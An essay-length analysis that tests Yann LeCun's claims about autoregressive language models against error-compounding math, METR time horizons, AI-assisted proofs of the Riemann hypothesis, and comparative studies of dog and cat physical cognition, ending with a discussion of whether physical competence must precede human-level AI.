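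These agents can intervene, so the causal hierarchy theorem doesn't rule out their success. The same is true of a model that changes a line of code and reruns a program, whether at work or during reinforcement learning. The theorem still applies when a model can neither read about a relevant experiment nor run one. A system that works only through a computer can experiment freely on software, but it needs a robot or a person to push a real cup for it.

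LeCun's alternative, learning from video, has the same limitation. Even V-JEPA 2 needed robot data to learn the effects of actions. The theorem gives more support to Sutton's demand that machines learn by acting than to LeCun's preference for video over text.

It is also weak support for starting with animal-level intelligence. A squirrel experiments, but so does an agent adjusting a simulated greenhouse. Bareinboim and colleagues also describe the ability to learn and use causal information as arguably a distinctive feature of humans.

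## Whether step-by-step generation can plan and solve new problems

An agent that repairs a greenhouse by experiment has to choose a long series of actions and keep track of what it learned from each one. LeCun has argued for years that language models are badly suited to such work. He thinks small errors build up as a model writes one token after another, and that the model never searches for a better answer.

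### How errors add up

Suppose each token has a probability e of sending the answer somewhere it cannot recover from. The answer is still sound after one token with probability 1 − e, after two tokens with probability (1 − e)², and after n tokens with probability

(1 − e)^n

If e, the chance of an error at each token, is 1 per cent, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37 per cent of the time. An answer of 1,000 tokens, a page or two of text, is correct about once in 23,000 attempts. Better training helps only to a limited extent. Half of all answers fail by about 70 tokens when e is 1 per cent, and by about 700 when it is 0.1 per cent, as Miranda (2026) explains in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*. In a post reproduced on the wiki page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun granted that training can make e smaller, but said that "one simply cannot eliminate the problem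 entirely". He wanted models that kept their fluency without being autoregressive.

The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about whether real systems behave like this. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun himself called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". Miranda lists two more assumptions, that e is the same at every position and that a model never recovers from a mistake.

The risk of error is not the same at every token. In a 1,000-token solution to a geometry problem, a model might make ten real decisions, such as which theorem to use, and most of the other tokens follow almost automatically. If the risk is 1 per cent at each decision and zero elsewhere, the solution is correct about 90 per cent of the time. Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, reaches the related conclusion that autoregressive generation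 does reduce reliability, but at a rate that depends on how the tokens of the answer are correlated.

Recovering from errors can make an even bigger difference. If the model, or a program that checks its work, catches and repairs 99 per cent of the errors, e falls from 0.01 to 0.0001. The success rate still falls exponentially, but a hundred times more slowly. Miranda also describes a mathematical model in which an answer can leave the right track and return to it. If the answer has a 1 per cent chance of leaving at each token and a 10 per cent chance of returning, its chance of being on track settles at 0.10 / (0.01 + 0.10), or 91 per cent, however long the answer gets.

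| Length of answer | No recovery | 99% of errors caught | 10% chance of recovery at each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 37% | 99% | 91% |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.004% | 90% | 91% |
| 10,000 tokens | practically 0 | 37% | 91% |

What counts as an error is also ambiguous. LeCun defines e as the chance that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. A mistake that the model later corrects doesn't count, because the answer can still end up correct. The rate of visible mistakes may therefore be much higher than e, so counting them in a transcript doesn't measure e.

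Coveney and Succi (2025) are more pessimistic, arguing in *The wall confronting large language models* that scaling reduces a model's uncertainty so slowly that no reasonable effort could make language models reliable enough for science. The Chinchilla formula gives this some support, since a hundredfold increase in computation lowered the loss by only about 6 per cent. But their argument is about the reliability of the model's own predictions, and scientists can use an unreliable source of ideas if they have a reliable way to reject the bad ones.

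### Fixed computation and search

LeCun also objects that a language model can't use more computation to answer a harder question. Each token takes one pass through the network, which requires roughly two operations per parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore uses about 1.4 × 10^11 operations for a one-token answer, whether it is asked if 7 is prime or if a 200-digit number is prime. LeCun told Fridman that the model would use no more computation on a question that no procedure can answer.

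He also said that total computation is proportional to the number of tokens, so a model can get around this limit by writing more of them. If the same model writes 10,000 tokens of working before it answers, it performs 1.4 × 10^15 operations. The forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* explains that the model carries no hidden state from one token to the next and simply applies the same function to a slightly longer text. But it can use whatever it has written in every later pass, and reasoning models have learned to use the text as scratch paper.

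Search requires alternatives and a way to compare them, which more computation alone doesn't provide. LeCun described to Fridman a system that would search for its answers. One network would output a single number, close to zero if an answer suits the question and large if it doesn't. The system would adjust an abstract representation of its answer until that number was as small as possible, and then a simple autoregressive decoder would put the answer into words. This is much like planning in JEPA, applied to conversation.

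Developers of language models added cruder forms of search, such as having a second network pick the best of many candidate answers. In LeCun and Manyika, LeCun compared this to chess and Go programs, in which one component proposes moves and another evaluates the resulting positions.

Sampling many answers works well if there is a way to identify the correct ones. The chance that every independent attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, just as the chance that a long unchecked answer is correct shrinks exponentially with its length. If one attempt in 100 solves a problem, 100 independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of including a solution, and 500 have a 99 per cent chance.

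Checking each step helps far more. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and the model gets each step right half the time. Without checking, its chance of getting the whole proof right is about 1 in 10^301. If a program checks every step and the model retries each one it gets wrong, it needs about 2,000 tries in total. Real proofs are harder because a valid step can still lead to a dead end, and the system then has to backtrack. But a reasoning model can do that too, by writing that an approach has failed and starting another.

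### How long a model can keep going

The research organisation METR measures how these improvements affect performance on long tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, where length is the time a skilled person takes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people on a range of software tasks and then ran models on them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. The longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

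In February 2026 METR estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval was wide because METR had few tasks left that were long enough for the model to fail. Several generations of stronger models have followed, and the leading ones now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

The philosopher Toby Ord used METR's data to examine something very like LeCun's formula. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), he proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. Its success rate on a task of t minutes is then

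2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50 per cent time horizon. If h is 60 minutes, the agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of 19 minutes, 90 per cent of the time on tasks of 9 minutes, and 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of 52 seconds. Ord found that this curve fitted the models fairly well. One would expect such a curve if a long task consists of many parts and failure at any part ruins the whole. People's success rates fell more slowly as tasks got longer, possibly because people are better at repairing their mistakes.

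Ord's result partly supports LeCun, since the models of early 2025 did fail at a roughly constant rate. But it also shows why his conclusion doesn't follow, because halving the failure rate doubles the horizon, and developers have halved that rate repeatedly without giving up autoregressive generation. LeCun is right that the rate will never reach zero, but a model only has to be reliable enough for the longest task that somebody wants done.

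Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied how models fail during long tasks. They removed the need for knowledge or planning by giving each model a table that matched words with numbers and telling it which words' numbers to add to a running total. Models that were perfect on the first step still failed later, and their error rate rose as the task continued. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier steps, the models made more new mistakes. Mistakes therefore made later mistakes more likely, which is worse than the independent errors that LeCun's formula assumes.

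Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided it. GPT-5 with reasoning carried out more than 1,000 steps in one go. The title refers to how easily short tests hide such progress. Raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 per cent, which looks negligible, multiplies by ten the number of steps a model can complete without error half the time.

### From retrieving answers to finding them

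A system could carry out a thousand steps without error and still be unable to think of anything new. In 2025 LeCun said that language models could retrieve answers but not invent solutions to new problems. A year earlier he had told Fridman that a model facing an unfamiliar situation would have to "regurgitate the template" it had learned in training. He added that most people don't invent their plans either, and that someone who had never heard of aeroplanes probably couldn't work out how to get from New York to Paris.

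In a debate with LeCun reported by The Decoder, the Google DeepMind physicist Adam Brown replied that models could solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data. That is good evidence that the models were not simply retrieving answers. But people had already solved those problems, mostly with well-known techniques, so LeCun could still say that the models were filling in templates. Open problems are a better test because nobody has an answer for the model to retrieve.

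Language models began to solve well-known open problems in 2026. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, OpenAI resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May and the Navier–Stokes problem in September. Navier–Stokes is one of the seven Millennium problems, each with a million-dollar prize. On 6 October the company released hundreds of results at once. Quanta Magazine, in *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), counts 377, while Williams counts 706.

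The best-documented search, in August, concerned the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 is that all the relevant points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line. These points determine how the prime numbers are spread out. Anthropic reports that Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked.

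Sumner told it to try again. Over the next day and a half, Claude coordinated about 60 copies of itself, which wrote hundreds of programs, ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros, and reviewed one another's work. Sumner contributed little more than messages such as "keep going". Claude proved that at least 67.2 per cent of the zeros are on the line, up from the previous best of 41.6 per cent, but it did not prove the hypothesis. Other copies then looked for counterexamples, proved the result again from scratch, and searched 54 papers to check that nobody had found it before.

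This work took 31 million output tokens. If a single error could have ruined it, Claude would have needed a fatal error rate below about 1 in 45 million tokens for even odds of success. Its actual error rate was far higher, since it began with 650 failures, but these did no lasting harm because Claude could recognise and abandon them. LeCun's formula doesn't fit this work because it describes a single unchecked answer, while Claude was running a search.

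### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The October release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the same conjecture. Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians had expected a proof to need new concepts, but OpenAI's proof needed none. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, whose own techniques the proof partly relies on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". People gave the system little help with most of the October results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that most of them came from a single prompt.

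On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which every step is precise enough for a computer to check. In their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after four checks:

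1. The statement is the version of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same exported proof.
3. Two independent programs confirmed that the code proves that statement and not some altered one.
4. Several independently written checkers accepted the exported proof.

Alpöge needed more than a prompt, and Torres describes months of repeated, expert-guided work. By Alpöge's own account, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge came up with the plan to combine two quite different ideas from a simplified problem and found the right setting to try it, and Claude then "far outpaced" him.

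His example concerns multiplicity, the number of times a zero repeats. An older proof of a related theorem depends on multiplicity, but it is hard to find an equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude had been considering a chain of operations called theta lifts, each of which would imitate multiplicity. Claude suggested that a sum of length X needs a chain of length √X, so a sum over the first million numbers would need a chain of 1,000. Alpöge expected that line alone to make his fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

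Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* concludes that the Riemann proof, unlike other recent results, seems to have needed its human guide's expertise. It would therefore be wrong to cite the proof as evidence that a language model can do such work alone. The August result is better evidence, because no expert guided Claude until after it had found the result.

These systems mostly combined existing ideas. Claude's August result joins two recent lines of work to a paper from 2000, and OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof is also a synthesis. A sceptic could hold this against them, but finding a connection that specialists have missed is one of the normal ways to solve a hard problem. Williams quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Tim Gowers, another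 leading mathematician, noted in July that OpenAI's solution to the unit distance problem had used difficult mathematics produced by people, but he thought no human should get credit for the solution.

LeCun's claim that language models can't invent solutions to new problems was therefore wrong. It's still unclear whether a language model can come up with a concept that reshapes a field, as group theory did for algebra. The Riemann proof may contain such a concept, but experts told Quanta Magazine that they couldn't make sense of Alpöge's outline, and written versions of the proof were more than 250,000 pages long.

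These results surprised others besides sceptics. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Good forecasters gave a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. Claude gave a 0.05 per cent chance of a proof within a 40-day window, and Mowshowitz reports that it called any estimate above 0.5 per cent badly miscalibrated.

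### Discovery without a proof checker

Mathematics is unusual because a computer can verify a finished answer, so tests of other kinds of problem matter more for the systems claim. ARC-AGI-3 puts players in unfamiliar games and scores them on how many actions they take compared with people, so pressing buttons at random until something works earns very little. The leading models scored below 1 per cent when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent later that year. The games are small and fully visible on a screen, but a player can't finish them efficiently without forming a theory of how they work and choosing actions that test it.

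*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested a skill closer to scientific work, deciding which experiments are worth running, on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments each time. The standard for comparison was the best attempt on each problem among 24 recruited experts. Claude Opus 5.5 could match that standard with about 43 per cent as much experimental computation, making it 2.3 times as efficient. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

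Choosing experiments well requires planning under uncertainty, so this result is harder for LeCun to dismiss than a proof. Still, AI research happens on a computer, and its experiments give a clear numerical result. The same model, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in only 3 per cent of the simulated repairs in which two controls worked mainly in combination. A model's judgement can evidently be excellent about training neural networks but much worse about a system with unfamiliar causes.

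### What LeCun and Sutton say now

LeCun's current answer is that mathematics and programming involve predictable sequences, while the physical world mostly doesn't. IT之家 reported this from Seoul six days after OpenAI's mass release.

This makes sense as a claim about what happens after each move, though it doesn't explain how anyone finds a proof. If a mathematician multiplies both sides of an equation by two, the result is certain, and a program can compute it at no risk. A system that searches for proofs therefore starts with a perfect model of its world, while a robot that pushes a cup has to learn what will happen and may learn it slightly wrong.

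Sutton drew this distinction in his September 2025 interview with Patel, when he likened mathematics to standard planning. He deserves more credit for it than LeCun does, because he said it before the results of 2026, while LeCun was still denying that language models could invent solutions. Sutton's version also explains why the successes came in proofs and programs, where a system can make thousands of mistakes without serious consequences and find out about each one.

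Contrary to LeCun's earlier claims, autoregressive models can sustain long work, spend more effort on harder problems and solve problems that nobody had solved before, without the very different design he had expected them to need. None of this evidence comes from the physical world, so it does not refute his claim about that.

The claim may also apply to some desk work. Williams suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. A wedding planner can't run the day 650 times and keep the best version, and no program can verify in advance that the seating plan will work. To search for a plan in such cases, a system has to predict how people and things will respond, and its search will be only as good as those predictions.

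## What a dog can do, and how machines compare

LeCun expects that machines will need a cat's or dog's kind of understanding to solve problems like the wedding, where nobody can test a plan in advance. "Dog-level" doesn't come with a test, but comparative psychologists, who give different species similar problems, have been testing dogs for more than a century. Their results make the dog an odd standard, because dogs are bad at some of the physical reasoning that LeCun's argument credits them with.

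### Pulling strings

In *Dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) fail to show understanding of means-end connections*, Osthaus, Lea and Slater (2005) put a treat on a string inside a low box with clear walls. The near end of the string stuck out under the front wall and had a wooden block on it for the dog to paw or bite. The dog could see the treat, the string and the block, so in principle it could work out the solution by looking.

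All 16 dogs in the first experiment learned to get the treat, and their times stopped improving after about five attempts. But when the team laid the string diagonally, 13 of the 16 pawed at least once at the wall beside the treat, where there was no string to pull. The team then gave other dogs two strings, only one with food on it, and recorded which string each dog pulled out first.

| Arrangement of the two strings | Is the food nearest the right string's end? | Dogs tested | Right on more than half of trials |
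|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, 10 or 20 cm apart | Yes | 24 | 22 |
| Straight, 50 cm apart | Yes | 24 (the same dogs) | 16 |
| Slanted, food on the outer string | Yes | 12 | 11 |
| Slanted, food in line with the empty string's end | No | 12 (the same dogs) | 5 |
| Crossed | No | 12 | 0 |

A dog that always pulled the string ending nearest the food would do well in the first three rows and badly in the last two. With crossed strings, the dogs chose correctly on 37.5 per cent of trials, which is below chance, and they did not improve over 20 trials. One weakness of the experiment is that a wrong choice had little consequence, since the dogs could then pull the other string and still eat the treat. Osthaus and colleagues also considered whether the dogs knew the right string but couldn't resist the nearer one, but saw no sign of this conflict.

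Cats did no better in a similar experiment. All 15 pulled in a single string with food on it, but none consistently chose the right string when given two parallel ones. Cats do seem to understand some things about hidden objects. MRCVSonline describes an experiment in which 30 cats paid more attention to containers that rattled, apparently because they expected something to fall out.

*In what sense are dogs special?* (Lea and Osthaus, 2018) reviewed the wider evidence and found a general consensus that dogs show "little or no insight" in physical problems. Insight here means solving a problem at first sight, without practice. Most dogs don't work out that a tube will carry a falling treat sideways, or how to open a latch to get out of a box. Exceptions include problems with simple containers and with strings that hang vertically. Dogs can also learn many of these tasks. In *Dogs learn to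 solve the support problem based on perceptual cues*, for example, Border collies learned to choose between two sliding boards. Highly trained dogs sometimes do better than ordinary pets at new tasks.

Some other animals are better at this. Raccoons seem to solve string problems easily. When researchers gave puzzle boxes to 39 species of carnivore, all three brown bears and six of eight river otters opened the box within their first three attempts, but none of the three wolves did. The researchers did not test dogs. The standard for solving physical problems might well have been higher if LeCun had chosen brown bears as his example.

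These results are awkward for LeCun because he wants machines to choose actions by predicting what each would lead to. Given crossed strings, a machine that worked as he intends would predict which one would move the treat when pulled. The dogs apparently didn't do this, so his design, if it worked, would be better than a dog at this problem. Requiring this kind of insight from a dog-level machine would be a mistake.

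### Expecting something and acting on it

Dogs look more capable when researchers measure what surprises them. In *Dogs' looking times and pupil dilation response reveal expectations about contact causality*, Völter and Huber (2021) showed 14 pet dogs animations of one ball rolling towards another. In one version, the first ball hit the second, stopped, and set it rolling. In the other, the balls moved in the same way, but the first stopped short of the second, which started rolling without being touched.

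An eye tracker recorded where the dogs looked and how wide their pupils were. When the balls did not touch, the dogs' pupils were larger, starting about a second after the second ball began to move. The dogs also looked at the first ball about two seconds longer on average in the ten seconds or so after the balls stopped. The simplest interpretation is that they expected a ball to need a push. Völter and Huber caution that looking times and pupil size are indirect evidence, since many things can affect them. Pet dogs have also seen a lot of balls, so the experiment can't show whether the expectation is innate.

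In later experiments, Völter, Tomašić and colleagues (2023, *Dogs’ expectations about occlusion events*) found that dogs looked longer when a hidden object failed to reappear as it should, and that they took account of the size of the screen hiding it. In a talk in Zurich in June 2026, LeCun said that babies take about nine months to learn about gravity and inertia, and that most animals take less. Yet when adult dogs watched an animated ball roll over a gap and either fall or hover, they gave no sign of expecting it to fall. This may be due more to the animation than to a poor grasp of gravity, since dogs are good at catching falling food.

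Researchers judge dogs by a fairly generous standard in these tests, since a group of dogs passes if it reacts more strongly, on average, to the impossible version of a scene. The first V-JEPA may already be close to a dog by that standard, because the claim that it had learned intuitive physics was based on its prediction errors. V-JEPA 2 scored near chance on IntPhys 2, where humans scored 96 per cent, but a human score is the wrong comparison for a claim about dogs.

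Having an expectation is also different from using it. Espinosa, Tecwyn and Buchsbaum (2021), in *Searching high and low*, let dogs watch a treat fall into a box and then search for it. Sometimes a solid shelf across the middle of the box stopped the treat halfway down. Over four studies with 64 dogs, the researchers gradually hid more of what happened:

1. When the dogs could see part of the shelf and the space beneath it, they searched in the right place.
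2. When they had fewer visual clues, or when there was no shelf, they learned the right place quickly.
3. When a cover hid the whole box and the shelf was there on some trials but not others, they chose at random and did not improve.

Children and macaques do this too. Five-month-old babies look longer when an object seems to pass through a solid barrier, but two-year-olds search a box like this one at random, and children don't get it right until about two and a half. Macaques also look surprised by an impossible event and then search in the wrong place on a similar task. So a child or animal can make a prediction without using it to decide what to do. A machine could have the same problem, which is a reason to test how it uses its world model as well as how well the model predicts.

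### What dogs are good at

Dogs are much better at finding their way around. According to Lea and Osthaus, they can take a new route to a familiar place, sometimes when blindfolded, and they remember which objects are where. Feral dogs may range over as much as 70 square kilometres. But dogs often fail at short detours, such as walking away from food to get round a fence, and they will repeat a route that used to work after somebody has blocked it. They do better at the fence after watching a person go round it.

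Dogs also learn quickly. With a single string, they made most of their improvement within five attempts, and they carried some of this learning over to a longer string. In *Popperian Dogs*, Huber (2026) describes a border collie whose owner had taught him the names of more than 200 objects. When the owner asked for a toy by a name he had never heard, the dog fetched the only object he didn't know. He seems to have worked out that the new word couldn't refer to any of the familiar objects. Only three of six dogs solved a more abstract puzzle of this kind on a touchscreen, so some dogs may lack this skill.

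Dogs' most impressive skills involve people. They follow a pointing hand better than chimpanzees do, and they notice what a person can see. In one experiment, dogs were quicker to steal forbidden food when the food was in the dark, even if a light was shining on the person who had forbidden it. In another, two people sat on either side of someone hiding food and looked in the same direction, but only one could see where the food went. The dogs couldn't see this themselves, but from the first trial they tended to trust the person who could.

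Huber's title refers to the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought it better to let one's hypotheses die than to die oneself. A Popperian animal tries out actions in its head and discards the bad ones. LeCun wants to build a machine that works in nearly the same way. Huber thinks dogs do this at least sometimes. His best examples are social. In one, a dog copies another dog's unusual method of pulling a rod with its paw, but only if the other dog's mouth was free and it could have used that instead, as dogs normally do. He admits that the findings are mixed and that dogs might do some of this by responding to what they can see, without considering what others are thinking.

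Understanding people poses different problems for a machine from stacking blocks or predicting collisions. GPT-4o had trouble with other people's viewpoints, which suggests that a dog may have been ahead of it there. But language models learn from a vast amount of writing about what people want and know, which ought to help them more with understanding people than with a dog's other abilities.

### Putting machines through animal tests

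Animal-AI is a simulated laboratory that tests machines in the ways psychologists test animals. The player controls a ball in a square arena and must reach green and yellow balls, which represent food, while avoiding dangers. Its 900 tasks are divided into ten levels, from reaching food in plain sight to using tools. More than 60 entrants competed in 2019, mostly with systems trained by reinforcement learning.

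In *A Little Less Conversation, A Little More Action, Please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 40 tasks that 59 children aged six to ten had already played. Each model received a picture of the arena and wrote a short script, such as "turn 90 degrees and go forward ten steps". The software ran the script and sent back a new picture. Each model tried every task three times.

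The models managed some of the tasks in the first two levels. After that they succeeded only occasionally, and they almost always failed on the hardest levels. The children did better at every level, and none of the models beat the ten best competition entrants at any level. The team then showed the models a worked example with pictures, much as the children had watched a two-minute video, but this made no clear difference overall.

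This was a hard way to play. A model that turned around saw nothing during the turn, so it could miss food directly to its side. It could write at most 30 scripts per attempt, and it started every task with no memory of the others, while the children had a chance to improve over all 40 tasks. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty of steering may have hidden some of what the models understood.

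The result also doesn't show how the models compare with animals, because a six-year-old is a much higher standard than a dog. The last level tests tool use, and Lea and Osthaus found no convincing case of a dog using a tool without training. A fair test of dog-level ability would put a dog and a robot in the same room, or at least compare a model with dogs task by task.

These models are also more than two years old. GPT-6 Astra has a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, so it would probably do far better in Animal-AI than GPT-4o did, though Animal-AI also requires players to remember what is behind them.

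### Learning to drive

LeCun's own tests come from everyday life, beginning with the teenager who he says can learn to drive in 20 hours. In Zurich he added that car companies have "literally millions of hours of training data" and still can't train a machine to drive as reliably by imitating people. One million hours is 50,000 times the teenager's 20. If the teenager's first 17 years also count as training, at 15 waking hours a day, the total is about 93,000 hours and the ratio falls to roughly eleven to one. Hardly any of those hours involved driving, though, so the teenager still gets much more out of less relevant experience.

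Engineers grade self-driving from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At level 3, the driver can look away in some conditions, and at level 5, the car can drive anywhere without help. LeCun said cars on sale to the public were at level 2 or 3 at best. Robotaxis are at level 4: they need no driver but work only within set areas and conditions. Waymo, Google's sister company, announced in July 2025 that its cars had driven 100 million miles with nobody at the wheel.

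LeCun doesn't count such heavily engineered cars as a counterexample. He defines intelligence as the ability to learn a new task with very little training, so a robotaxi could become safer than every human driver and still fail his test. The definition is reasonable, but his test measures how quickly a machine learns, and a machine could do a lot of useful work without passing it.

### Clearing the table

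LeCun's second test is housework. He said a ten-year-old can do most of what people would want from a domestic robot the first time somebody asks. The main attempt to build such a robot uses vision-language-action models. Developers start with a language model that also processes images, then train it on recordings of robots at work so that it can turn a camera image and an instruction into movements.

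Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, builds robot control directly on a language model. Its developers divided each kind of movement into 256 steps and represented each step with a token. If a gripper can move within a range of 10 centimetres, for example, one step is about 0.4 millimetres. The network outputs a movement the same way it outputs a word. RT-2 succeeded at 62 per cent of tasks in situations missing from its robot training. Its predecessor, which lacked RT-2's training on web text and images, succeeded at 32 per cent, so knowledge from the web evidently helped the robot to act.

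In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested a model called π0.5 in homes that were not in its training data. That data included about 400 hours of mobile robots doing housework in around 100 homes, along with a much larger mixture of web data and recordings of other robots. A robot running the model could put dishes in a sink or tidy a bedroom, though it still made mistakes. As the developers added more training homes, the model's performance approached that of a version trained in the test homes.

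π0.5 first writes out the next step in words, such as picking up a plate, and a second part of the network turns this into smooth movements. The language model therefore decides what to do, and the other part decides how to move the arm. This fits the systems claim fairly well, although the part that moves the arm doesn't generate one token after another.

A profile published with the transcript of LeCun's Zurich talk reports that he has called vision-language-action models "doomed" and thinks they work badly without vast amounts of training data. He has a point about data, since a ten-year-old can clear a table without first practicing for 400 hours in 100 homes. But "doomed" is a much stronger claim, and these models do carry some skills into new homes and improve with more varied training. V-JEPA 2, his side's best-documented robot system, needed less than 62 hours of robot video, but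 it only moved single objects around a table and relied on pictures of the goal.

The bigger problem for now is reliability. If a robot handles each object correctly 95 per cent of the time, it will clear 20 objects without a mistake only 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent, it will succeed 82 per cent of the time, which still means a mistake at almost one meal in five. A robot can try again after missing a spoon, but not after breaking a glass. When the company 1X began taking orders for a household humanoid in October 2025, it planned to have remote human operators guide the robot through chores it hadn't learned.

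*Physical AI*, an October 2026 monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, still describes the task ahead as getting from "narrow automation" to systems that generalise better. It also treats sustained work as a separate problem from succeeding at individual attempts. A video of a robot folding a shirt is evidence only about individual attempts.

### Jumping like a cat

LeCun also often points out that a house cat can plan a series of jumps to reach a place. Machines have made more progress with jumping than with planning. In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University reported that a small four-legged robot could jump onto obstacles twice its height and across gaps twice its length. It had learned by reinforcement learning in a simulator, and used a single camera to see what was in front of it.

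This is part of what animals do, and the robot managed it without a language model or a JEPA. But a robot on an obstacle course doesn't have to do other things a cat does, such as deciding to get on top of the wardrobe, judging whether the chair on the way will hold still, and changing its mind if the dog is in the room.

### A checklist for dog-level AI

The abilities below don't include driving or clearing tables, which dogs can't do, and they don't require insight into crossed strings. A machine built around a language model could pass some of these tests, and one with a quite different design could pass others.

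| Ability | What dogs do | Where machines stand |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting objects to persist and to move only when pushed | React more strongly, on average, when an animation breaks these rules | Perhaps comparable on simple clips, but V-JEPA 2 is near chance on harder ones |
| Finding food that has fallen out of sight | Succeed with some visual clues, and guess when a cover hides everything | The language models of 2024 mostly failed at similar tasks in simulation |
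| Running and jumping over obstacles | Do it every day | Four-legged robots can do it on test courses |
| Finding a new route to a familiar place | Do it well, sometimes blindfolded | Robotaxis do it within their service areas |
| Learning a new physical trick | Improve within about five attempts at pulling a string | Robot models usually need many recordings, and developers have to retrain them to make the learning last |
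| Following a pointing hand and noticing what people can see | Do it very well | GPT-4o was poor at judging other viewpoints, and a fair test would use a newer model in a robot |
| Getting around an unfamiliar home all day without help | Do it routinely | Robots have done short chores in new homes, with mistakes |

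## Whether physical competence must come first, and what follows for forecasts

If LeCun is right about the order, human-level AI can't arrive before dog-level AI, so his claim affects forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, unlike his advice about where research should start. The main evidence on both sides is that machines can prove famous theorems but still make mistakes when they clear a table.

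### Ghosts and animals

The best-known reason to doubt that physical competence must come first comes from Andrej Karpathy's *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), an essay he wrote after listening to Sutton's interview with Patel. Karpathy considers a language model a "fundamentally different kind of point in the space of possible intelligences" (quoted in escarpment's *speaking with ghosts*), rather than an unfinished animal or person. He calls it a ghost because it is distilled from documents people left behind. Evolution and training differ so much that they could easily produce the same abilities in a different order.

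Karpathy also suggests that ghosts may be to animals as planes are to birds, a line that Hua quotes in *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts*. A plane can carry hundreds of people across an ocean but can't land on a branch, and people didn't have to build a mechanical bird before they could build planes.

Brooks's story about the Boeing 747 makes almost the opposite point, since the engineers in it copy the seats and miss what keeps the plane in the air. The two analogies are compatible, because planes need lift as birds do, even though they have no feathers. LeCun could accept Karpathy's comparison and reply that intelligence needs the ability to predict the consequences of one's actions, as flight needs lift. He may be right, but this ability may not require physical intuition. A system that searches for proofs also has to judge where each step will lead, and it can learn to do this without knowing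 anything about physical objects such as cups.

Karpathy thinks developers might gradually fine-tune their ghosts to be more like animals, in which case the animal abilities would come late. But he did not expect human-level AI soon. Hua lists his interview with Patel from later the same month under the title "AGI is still a decade away". So someone can reject LeCun's order without forecasting an early date.

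### A gap that supports both sides

Almost anyone who could prove the Riemann hypothesis could also clear a table. A machine that helps with the proof but can't reliably clear the table must lack something people have, and proving more theorems probably won't supply it. Some optimists agree, including Patel (2026), whose *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence because it can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor.

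The same gap shows that machines can do research mathematics without the abilities they still lack. Evidently they can do without the sense of space and cause that people get from handling things, or can get enough of it from text, though before 2026 one could reasonably have guessed that research mathematics depends on that sense. If machines acquire a mental skill while still less capable than a dog in a physical setting such as a kitchen, that skill does not require a dog's abilities.

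The leading systems of late 2026 write software, find proofs, work out unfamiliar games and choose experiments. This range makes their success harder to dismiss as a series of special cases than earlier success at chess. LeCun's supporters can point out that computers beat the world chess champion in 1997 without getting any closer to human-level intelligence, but the program that won only played chess.

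Video editing is a useful example of what models still can't do, because an editor works entirely on a computer. Models may fail at it because they don't understand how people and objects move, which would support LeCun's view. Or they may fail because an editor has to learn one client's taste over several months, and models don't retain what they learn from their work. Patel has argued for the second explanation for a year and a half. Dogs do retain what they learn from experience, so even under this explanation models would lack something that animals have. But they would lack an ability to learn rather than knowledge of objects, and developers might find a way to give them this ability without building a robot.

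### From automated research to robots

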